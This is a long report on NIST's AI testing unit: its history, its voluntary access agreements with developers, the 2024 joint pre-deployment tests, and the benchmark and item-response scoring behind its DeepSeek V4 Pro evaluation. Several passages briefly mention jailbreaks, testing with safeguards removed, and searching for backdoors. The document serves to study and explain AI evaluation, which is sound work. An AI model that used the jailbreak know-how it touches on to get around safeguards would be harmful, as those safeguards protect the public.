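# NIST as an Independent Tester of AI Systems, and the Limits on What It Can Test

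## What NIST is and how it came to test AI models

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a measurement laboratory within the US Department of Commerce. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and renamed it in 1988. Its staff of roughly 3,400 maintain the national standards of measurement, calibrate instruments, run official time services and write technical guidance for industry and government. Since 2023, a small unit inside NIST has also tested the most capable AI models, both American and foreign. The unit began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. This report calls the unit "the Center" under all three names.

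NIST is not a regulator. In the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, Congress set it up as a "science, engineering, technology, and measurement laboratory" with functions such as helping industry develop measurement methods, keeping custody of the national standards and signing cooperative research agreements. None of these lets NIST license a product, fine a company or keep anything off the market. *NIST*, a reference entry from the engineering association IEEE, likewise describes a non-regulatory agency that does not enforce standards. A NIST standard binds a company only when another body makes it binding, for instance by writing it into a regulation or a contract.

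In *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the Associated Press contrasts the Center with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. The Center can test AI models, but it cannot set a standard that a model must meet.

Congress had given NIST work on AI before the Center existed. The U.S. Code's *Standards for artificial intelligence* gives NIST the mission of advancing frameworks, standards and guidelines for AI. A later subsection, as published by FindLaw, gave the director two years from January 2021 to develop a risk management framework. In January 2023, NIST released the framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. Testing models also raises the kinds of problems that NIST's scientists know from other fields. There is no agreed unit for a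 model's skill at breaking into computers, and two laboratories that test the same model with different tools or time limits can report quite different scores.

NIST's lack of coercive power probably helped too. A test before release requires a company to hand over an unreleased product, and companies have less to fear from a laboratory than from an agency that could use the results against them. However, a developer can refuse. There is also some tension between the Center's testing and NIST's older purpose, because the Center examines the products of companies that its parent agency is meant to help. *The National Institute of Standards and Technology* (Sargent, 2021), an overview for Congress, explains that the law directs NIST to provide technical services that help US industry compete.

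### What there is to test

An AI model is a program whose behavior comes mainly from training on data rather than from rules written by programmers. Training sets the values of a very large number of internal parameters, or weights. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Many developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access to these closed models. A tester usually needs the developer's help to examine a closed model before release. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so a tester can examine it without permission. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that NIST evaluated in April 2026, is open-weight.

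Most models have safeguards, meaning training and filters that should make them refuse harmful requests. These refusals can make it hard to measure what a model is able to do. If a model declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester cannot tell whether it could have explained. Developers therefore often give the Center versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Checking whether the safeguards work requires a separate test with them in place.

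The most common tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. One example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the data company Scale AI developed in partnership with the Center. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that the models generally answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%.

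Question sets of this sort suit a model that only answers questions. An agent is a model that works through many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. The model still only produces output, mostly text. Software around it, called the scaffold, passes instructions from that output to the tools, returns the results to the model, and repeats the cycle until the task ends. A better scaffold can raise the score of an unchanged model, so an agent's score measures the model and the scaffold together.

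Agents are also harder to grade. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The final booking may look successful even though the agent made a huge mistake along the way, and finding that mistake requires looking at the whole sequence of steps.

### Two testing arms

Two parts of NIST test AI. The older is the Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), which ran public evaluations of speech recognition, text search and face recognition long before today's models existed. NIST typically supplies the data and scoring method for these evaluations, and companies and universities submit their systems.

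ITL continues this work with programs that include GenAI and ARIA, which NIST (2026) described in slides for its outside advisory committee. GenAI supports evaluations of generative systems across text, images, video, code and deepfakes, and ARIA gives organizations resources for judging the effects of the AI systems they deploy. ITL also writes guidance. Under its "zero drafts" project, for example, NIST prepares early texts of AI standards and works with outside parties to submit them to the private bodies that adopt standards.

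The Center concentrates on frontier models and national security. The same slides divide its testing into four kinds:

- automated tests of general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics;
- tests of dual-use ability, meaning ability with both peaceful and harmful uses, in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology;
- quick evaluations of new Chinese frontier models;
- tests of how well agents resist attack.

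The Center also chairs TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a taskforce through which specialists from the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health contribute to evaluations. According to Edwards, the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models.

The division of labor is not strict, since the Center also writes guidance, including draft guidelines on automated evaluations, and works with ITL on standards. But a NIST result on a new American or Chinese frontier model almost certainly comes from the Center.

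### From the AI Safety Institute to the present Center

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers. Within days, the administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, which it placed inside NIST.

The Institute's dealings with companies were voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to work with it on safety evaluations of their major models, and it tested models before release jointly with its British counterpart. A consortium for outside organizations opened in 2024 with about 200 members. Elizabeth Kelly, the Institute's first director, described an agenda of reducing the risks of models and watermarking synthetic content so that people can tell it from real content, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety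 Institute*.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, as the law firm Linklaters noted in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, but the Institute remained. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and gave it a new mandate. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that others had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

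The mandate changed less than this language might suggest. The Center stayed within NIST, kept its voluntary agreements and went on testing. Its mandate now covered "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" instead of the broad heading of "safety". The Center also became responsible for assessing foreign AI systems and opposing foreign regulation of American ones.

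The White House gave NIST more work on July 23, 2025, when it released America's AI Action Plan, which recommends more than 90 federal actions. By NIST's count, over 25 of them name the agency. Much of this is ordinary work for a measurement laboratory. Under the plan, NIST is to support the science of evaluating models, build and maintain tests related to national security, and publish guidelines so that other agencies can evaluate AI systems themselves. It is also to help create technical standards for high-security AI data centers, and to consider turning its deepfake-detection program, Guardians of Forensic Evidence, into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark. Finally, it is to convene industry and academic groups in fields such as healthcare and energy, partly to measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks.

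Two of the tasks are plainly political. One is to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. The Center addressed this in its work on the Chinese company DeepSeek. The other is to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST still listed that revision as future work in March 2026.

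The change of emphasis extended to NIST's consortium of outside partners. FedScoop reported in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* that NIST had dropped "Safety" from the consortium's title and changed its scope, following a recommendation in the plan. By then the consortium had grown to about 280 members, but NIST had not published records of its meetings or accomplishments.

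In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary framework for early government access to advanced models, and the Center has a part in it. The unit received its latest name that autumn. The executive branch made both name changes without an act of Congress, though some members of Congress have tried to give the unit a basis in law. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, a bill, would have required the head of NIST to establish an AI institute within a year, and an April 2026 draft bill from the Office of Rep. Lieu (2026) has a section on the Center.

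### Present duties, and the meaning of "SI"

NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the Center six duties. In plainer words, it is to:

- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards;
- sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may put national security at risk;
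- assess what American and adversary systems can do, how widely people adopt foreign systems, and where international competition stands;
- look for security flaws and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways to control a system or change its behavior;
- coordinate evaluation methods and tests with other agencies, among them the Departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies;
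- represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and work for US dominance of international AI standards.

The last of these is advocacy and has little to do with measurement. The whole list is nearly word for word the one the Department of Commerce issued in June 2025. Apart from the change from "AI" to "SI", the main difference is that the older text names ITL as the Center's partner on standards, while the newer one mentions only "NIST staff".

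"SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", and in federal documents it means AI. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order that tells agencies to use the new term in place of "artificial intelligence" as far as the law permits. The text, which the Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, applies the term to exactly the technologies that the existing statutory definition of AI covers. That definition seems wide enough to include a spam filter, since it covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set (Business Today, *'AI is like fake news'*).

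Researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean an AI that outperforms humans at every conceivable task, so Tom's Hardware warned in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* that the term could cause confusion. NIST's use of "SI" does not imply that such a system exists. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, which NIST published in November 2026, is about AI-driven uplift, the improvement in a person's performance that comes from AI help.

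Both "AI" and "super intelligence" will remain in use for some time. Agencies do not have to rewrite older regulations, contracts or historical documents, as MeriTalk pointed out in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, and statutes keep their wording until Congress amends them. By September 30 NIST had retitled its AI topic page *Super intelligence*, but the page still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework". The legal definition could also change, since the order gave the President's science adviser 60 days to propose a new one.

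### Three senses of "independent"

People who call the Center an independent tester, or who doubt that it is one, may have any of three things in mind.

A tester is independent in method when it writes its own tests, holds its own data and runs the tests itself. This independence can be partial. A laboratory that reruns a public benchmark does the runs itself but doesn't hold its own data, and a developer may have trained its model on the questions. For its experiments on attacks against agents, the Center built a replica of Google's office software from scratch and filled it with thousands of realistic files, according to NIST. For other tests it uses private benchmarks from outside groups. NIST went further in July 2026 with the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades models in select areas on exclusive data, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

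The Center's independence from political direction depends on who can choose the models it tests, change its findings or withhold them. It is part of a cabinet department and has no permanent director. The Associated Press called it "an independent division" of the Commerce Department, but in the same story two former officials said that its connection to the White House was growing closer and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might alter or mute findings in deference to the industry. Others thought that closeness to the President could bring the Center more prominence and perhaps more money.

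The clearest difference between the Center and the firms that AI companies hire to check their work is that the Center is independent of the developer. At a meeting on December 3, 2026, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the month, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Such an auditor may be rigorous, but the company selects it and can limit what it sees. The Center is publicly funded, at about $10 million a year, and no developer can dismiss it. To test an unreleased model, though, it too depends on the developer for access.

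## How NIST gets access to the models it tests

The Center downloads open-weight models and tests closed models under voluntary agreements with the companies that make them. The leading American models are closed, while the Chinese models in its latest published evaluations are open-weight, so the Center generally relies on agreements to test American models and downloads Chinese ones.

### Open-weight models

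The Center can test an open-weight model without negotiating with the developer. It loads the downloaded weights onto rented servers and runs its test questions on its own copy. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro this way, as well as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. In late November, the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the latest that NIST listed on the Center's page.

The Center had tried this route much earlier, in October and November 2024, when it tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B jointly with the British and Singaporean institutes. NIST acknowledged in its account of the exercise that some of the benchmarks were probably too easy to show differences between strong models. The three institutes used them anyway because they mainly wanted to learn how to run a test together.

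A tester that has a model's weights can rerun a test months later on exactly the same model, retrain the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, and keep the test questions on its own machines. It can also test the model without the developer knowing.

However, the weights do not reveal what data the developer trained on, and a downloaded copy lacks any filters that the developer adds to its own app. The Center also gets the model no earlier than anyone else. By the time it finds a dangerous ability, other people may already have downloaded the weights, and nobody can recall them.

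Private testers face the same division. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists its past work in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It labels its tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models "No company involvement" and its tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models "Partnership".

### Closed models

Before release, only the developer can supply a closed model. After release, the Center could buy access like any customer, but it would get the version with full safeguards, and developers' terms of service commonly forbid trying to defeat those safeguards. According to NIST's March 2026 slides, the Center's memoranda with frontier developers provide privileged access before and after release. They also waive the terms of service so that the Center can look for security flaws and try jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Results are shared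 confidentially, and developers can use them to improve their safeguards.

During a test, the Center's software connects to the model through the developer's interface and runs any commands from the model in an isolated environment. When the developer has reduced or removed the model's safeguards, the Center can observe abilities that ordinary customers never see.

The Center still learns little about how the developer made the model. It also cannot tell from the outside whether the version it tests is the one that will go on sale, although it can check again if it has access after release. The test questions pass through the developer's servers, so the Center has to trust the developer not to keep them.

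### Terms of the agreements

The Center announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on August 29, 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each is a memorandum of understanding that sets up a framework for the Center to receive major new models before and after their public release. The parties also agreed to study how to evaluate capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The Center planned to work with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

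The announcement did not say what counts as a "major" model, how long before release a company should provide it, or how much time testers should have. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding.

Some of this feedback led to changes in the companies' products. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes how the Center worked with the UK institute to help the two companies find security problems in their systems. The companies published the accounts of what they had fixed, and NIST directed readers to their websites.

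On May 5, 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a statement it later removed from its website. According to the statement, the agreements cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and other research. They build on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to match the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. The trade publication CIO Dive identified these as the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, which would bring the number of companies with known agreements to five.

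The May agreements also support testing in classified settings, because some test questions are themselves sensitive. For example, a realistic test of whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon might use information that the government cannot put on an ordinary server, let alone a developer's. The Center's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, so other agencies presumably lead the classified ones.

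Those agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the Center has chaired since the taskforce was created in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members, including the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories. By May 2026, participants came from more than 10 agencies. They develop tests together, carry out joint risk assessments and try to make models misbehave. The subjects range from nuclear, chemical and biological security to critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The taskforce gives the Center, a small unit, access to expertise that it could not hire. The Center also passes findings to national security agencies for use in their own work, so government officials may read evaluations that are never made public.

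Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 added another voluntary arrangement for "covered frontier models", which are those that cross a classified threshold for cyber capability. The government asks participating developers to give it access to each such model for up to 30 days before they first release it to trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency, not the Center, decides which models qualify.

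### Many evaluations, few public reports

In May 2026, NIST counted more than 40 evaluations but did not list them. It gave that figure right after describing the evaluations its agreements make possible, so the figure may leave out the Center's evaluations of Chinese models, which it tested without an agreement.

The public has seen only a few of the 40 evaluations. NIST's list of the Center's news up to June 2026 includes four reports on particular models or groups of models. Two cover the joint tests with the UK institute in 2024, and two cover DeepSeek models. Even if all four are among the 40, about nine in ten remain unpublished. The list has no report on a new American model after OpenAI's o1 in December 2024.

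There are good reasons to keep some results private. A report on an unreleased model could expose a company's plans, and a detailed account of a jailbreak could help people use it. Developers might also share less if they expected every result to become public. But outsiders can't tell from the number of evaluations how long each test took, what the Center found or whether a developer changed anything as a result.

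### The joint tests of 2024

The Center's two joint tests with the UK institute are the clearest public examples of how it examines a closed model before release. The first was of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on October 22, 2024, and the second was of OpenAI's o1, released on December 5. Both models are now far behind the most capable ones.

Anthropic supplied a pre-release version of its model. OpenAI supplied an early version of o1 that lacked some of the safeguards planned for release and often made errors when calling tools or formatting its output. The testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. In their technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the institutes then called themselves, warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher on many of the tests.

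Neither technical report says how many days the testers had, only that access lasted for a "limited period". The report on Claude, also by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), describes what they did in that time:

1. Staff ran early versions of the tests on a set of practice tasks and read the results for faults that might hold the model back.
2. They changed the prompts and the test environments to fix those faults.
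3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. They reviewed the results, corrected a few remaining bugs and wrote up their findings.

With o1, problems remained after the full run, so staff went back to the practice tasks and then ran everything again. Getting the model to work properly therefore took up much of a short access period.

Both tests covered biology, cybersecurity and software development, including AI development. The Claude test also covered safeguards, and both institutes found that jailbreaks could often get around them. For o1, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the model's hacking attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology testing.

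The table below shows four results from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. "Best other" is the highest score among the older models the testers ran for comparison.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best other | o1 | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges (the Center) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
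| Improving a machine-learning model, where 100% is the best human improvement (the Center) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK institute) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK institute) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Some of these gaps are tiny. With 40 challenges, the difference between 32.5% and 35% is one challenge. The low software engineering score for o1 may partly reflect its trouble with tools, since an agent that gets its commands wrong will fail tasks it could otherwise complete. The two published accounts of the o1 test also differ on one result. Its score on the UK institute's hacking tasks at "cybersecurity apprentice" level is 36% in the overview and 46% in the technical report.

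In biology, the Center found that Claude scored well below human experts on most groups of multiple-choice research questions. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, Claude did better than the experts when the Center gave it specialist software. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings for either model.

Both technical reports warn against treating the results as a sign that a model is safe or fit for release. The tests covered only a few subjects, and judging the size of a risk would require information the tests did not provide. The reports also caution against using the scores to rank models. In the Claude test, for example, the institutes had tuned their agents to work especially well with Claude.

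Several of the limits could have made the scores too low. The institutes spent much less on each task than it would have cost to pay a person to do it, and a user willing to spend more might get better results. The institutes also expected the public to discover techniques, including ways around the safeguards, that they had not found in the time available. A high score shows that the model can do the task, so it is stronger evidence than a low score, which may only mean that the testers ran out of time.

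The developers received the first findings before releasing their models, so they had a chance to act on them. The public saw results four weeks after the release of Claude and about two weeks after the release of o1. OpenAI's system card for o1, which describes the model's safety testing, mentioned the government tests but not their results.

### What a developer can withhold

A developer can narrow the Center's access without leaving an agreement. It can supply a model a week before release instead of a month, leave some safeguards in place, or limit how many questions the testers may send. It could also treat a new model as too minor to test, or end the agreement. NIST cannot compel a company to continue, and the public might not learn of a change because NIST does not publish a list of the models it has received.

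Relying on voluntary access could also make the Center more cautious. Testers have a reason to avoid upsetting a company whose next model they will need, and a company with a worrying model has the most to lose from giving them access. But the Center offers companies government specialists and security advice that they would struggle to get elsewhere. Staying in a voluntary program also helps a company argue that compulsory testing is unnecessary. These benefits may well keep companies cooperating, but the companies still decide how much they cooperate.

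METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows how much more a developer can choose to reveal. To find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research, METR interviewed employees and analyzed internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks, including scores for unreleased models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to AI. A tester with access only to finished models could have compared their scores, but would have struggled to work out how much AI had contributed to developing the models.

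Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

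METR could still share its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and tell readers whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted material. It could also disagree with the company. After reading a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

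In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argued that the company could not make all its safety information public, and that outside evaluators with deep access could report on it instead.

NIST has not announced that the Center has comparable access to a company's staff and internal records, or a comparable right to tell the public what a developer has withheld. The Center can draw on classified expertise from other agencies, which a nonprofit generally lacks. Both kinds of tester depend on the company's consent.

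### Testing without exposing secrets, and testing as a buyer

Part of the access problem is technical, because a test has to bring the model and the questions together. Ordinarily, either the developer can see the questions or the tester gets a copy of the model. In March 2026 the Center signed a cooperative research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds open-source software for computing across organizations without pooling their data. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the two organizations will study ways to run evaluations when the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential.

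They plan to use OpenMined's software, including a tool called PySyft. Typically, a researcher using PySyft sends code to the organization that holds the private data, which checks the code, runs it on its own machines and returns only the result. The Center could similarly receive a model's scores without receiving its weights. Keeping the test questions secret from the developer as well would require an added safeguard, such as a protected machine that neither side can look inside. The agreement is for research, and NIST's announcement does not name any model that the Center will test this way. Better software could remove one reason for a developer to refuse testing, but the Center would still need the developer's consent.

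The government has more leverage when it is a customer. Also in March 2026, the Center formed a partnership with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies and runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try out AI models. According to GSA, the Center will supply testing tools and advice on methods, and help GSA choose benchmarks and try models on real government work. The two will also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. This testing is meant to show whether a product suits an agency's needs, which is different from testing whether a model with its safeguards removed could help someone build a weapon.

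FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reported that GSA did not respond when asked whether it would publish the assessments. Separately, GSA had drafted a contract clause that would give the government the right to evaluate AI systems it buys, including for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content". The draft would also require contractors to allow their systems to be used for "any lawful Government purpose", an issue that appears to have led to a clash between Anthropic and the Pentagon and a government-wide ban on the company. If GSA adopts the clause, a company could still refuse evaluation, but it would lose the sale.

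## How NIST measures what a model can do

Once the Center has a model, it has to turn the model's behavior into numbers it can compare across models. Its fullest public accounts of this work concern Chinese models. In *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published on May 1, 2026, the Center concluded that DeepSeek's new model was about eight months behind the best publicly released American models. Several other measurements found a smaller gap, in one case only about two months. Most of the disagreement comes from choices that a tester has to make between downloading the weights and announcing a result.

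### Running the model

The Center ran V4 on its rented servers with the settings that DeepSeek recommends. They include how much text the model can take in at once, how randomly it chooses words, and how long it can reason before it answers. A bad setting can make a good model look weak. For example, if the limit on reasoning is too low, the model may have to stop before it reaches an answer it could have found.

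The Center checked for such errors by running GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and reproduced DeepSeek's reported result. This is good evidence that the model was working properly on short questions, but weaker evidence for long tasks with tools, where a setup can go wrong in more ways.

The Center had an extra reason to run this kind of check on Z.ai's GLM-5.2. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center tested a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. Compression stores each weight less precisely, which can reduce a model's ability. The Center reproduced Z.ai's results on both GPQA-Diamond and a 2026 mathematics competition, so the loss was probably small.

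For multi-step tasks, the Center also has to choose a scaffold and decide when to stop the model. It ran V4 and the American models in ReAct, a simple scaffold that comes with the UK institute's testing software. In ReAct, the model reasons about what to do next, issues a command, reads the result and starts again.

The models also had the same token limit. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. The Center allowed 1 million "weighted" tokens for tasks in two of its benchmarks and 500,000 for tasks in a third. Each token the model writes counts in full, each new token it reads counts as 25% of a token, and each repeated token it reads counts as 2%.

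The low weight given to repeated text matters because an agent usually rereads the record of its work at every step. For example, an agent might write 200,000 tokens and read 400,000 new ones, but take in 10 million in total because of the rereading. Its weighted total would be 200,000 + 92,000 + 200,000 = 492,000, which is just short of the lower limit.

Testing models under identical conditions is fair in one sense, but it may not show any model at its best. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, objected that developers train their models to work in richer scaffolds, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. They cited Bun, a programming tool that had moved from one programming language to another with a million lines of changes, while benchmarks run in simple scaffolds suggested that models could not yet do such work. They favored letting each model use the scaffold and prompts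 that suit it best.

That would probably give a better estimate of what each model can do for a skilled user, but the comparison would then also reflect differences between scaffolds. The Center doesn't always follow its own rule. It used a prompt from Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

### The nine benchmarks

The Center tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains. Two of them account for much of the result.

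The Center built PortBench to test software engineering. The model receives a command-line tool, a program that people operate by typing commands, and has to rewrite it in a different programming language. The Center then runs hidden test cases on the new version and reports the percentage it passes.

CTF-Archive-Diamond tests hacking with 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges from a cybersecurity platform that Arizona State University developed. In a typical challenge, the solver has to find and exploit a weakness in a program to reach a hidden piece of text, the flag. Grading is easy because a solver who produces the right flag has almost certainly broken in.

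Of the other benchmarks, SWE-Bench Verified tests whether models can fix real problems that users reported in public software projects. ARC-AGI-2 uses abstract reasoning puzzles, FrontierScience uses difficult science problems, and the three mathematics benchmarks use advanced high school competition questions. The table gives the results for V4, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The last row gives the Center's overall estimate of each model's ability, with a 95% confidence interval.

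| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated) |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
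| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All | Estimated ability | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

The table has no ARC-AGI-2 score for GPT-5.4 mini because of technical problems with the run. V4's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond is partly a prediction, because the Center ran V4 on only some of the challenges and used a statistical model to estimate how it would have done on the full set. It did not say why it did this. The Center was still using the estimate when it published its GLM-5.2 results in July.

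The tasks in PortBench and in the version of ARC-AGI-2 that the Center used are held out, meaning they are not public, though a few outside parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Holding tasks out lowers the risk that a developer has trained its model on them. That risk is especially high for SWE-Bench Verified, which draws on well-known public code. A model that saw a repair in training can reproduce it even if it can't repair anything new.

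V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified and by 34 on PortBench. The gap may be wider on PortBench because that benchmark is harder, and so better at separating the strongest models from the rest. The wider gap is not enough to conclude that DeepSeek trained on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public. GPT-5.4 mini shows almost the same drop as V4 between the two benchmarks, from 73% to 41%, and V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, another public benchmark.

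Outsiders cannot check a private benchmark. They cannot see whether the PortBench tasks are reasonable, whether the hidden test cases contain errors, or whether the scaffold handles some models badly. In May, the Center said it would publish a detailed description of PortBench, which would help but would not let anyone rerun the test. The tasks in the other seven benchmarks are public, and so are V4's weights, so anyone with enough hardware could repeat that part of the Center's work.

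The Center's main defense against the charge of cherry-picking tests is that it committed to the whole suite in advance. This kept it from dropping a benchmark after seeing V4 do well on it, but doesn't rule out a suite that favored American models from the start. The commitment also didn't cover how the Center presented its results. Its chart comparing its own findings with DeepSeek's shows only benchmarks on which V4 lagged, and leaves out the mathematics tests on which V4 came close to GPT-5.5.

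### From nine scores to one

The Center ranks models using a method inspired by item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates the models' ability and the tasks' difficulty together. Averaging the nine percentages would rank models poorly, because many older models were never run on the newer benchmarks and a point gained on an easy benchmark is worth less than one gained on a hard benchmark.

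The version that the Center chose has one formula:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The symbol σ (sigma) stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The result, p, is the probability that the model solves the task. When ability equals difficulty, θ − δ is zero and p is 50%. It rises toward 100% as ability increases above difficulty and falls toward zero as ability drops below it.

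The Center doesn't know θ or δ beforehand, so it records how the models did on each task in a large grid, and a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. For the V4 evaluation, the grid covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including some older ones. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests, as long as enough of them overlap. This also let the Center estimate V4's missing hacking results. If a model has solved most challenges of a certain difficulty, the Center can use the formula to predict how often it would solve others of similar difficulty.

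The Center reports a model's ability in points, on a scale similar to chess Elo ratings. A model that leads another by 400 points has ten times the other's odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4's. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, and it should solve the task about 93% of the time. The formula gives the same answer, since 400 points correspond to a difference of about 2.3 in θ, 460 points correspond to about 2.65, and σ(2.65) is 0.93.

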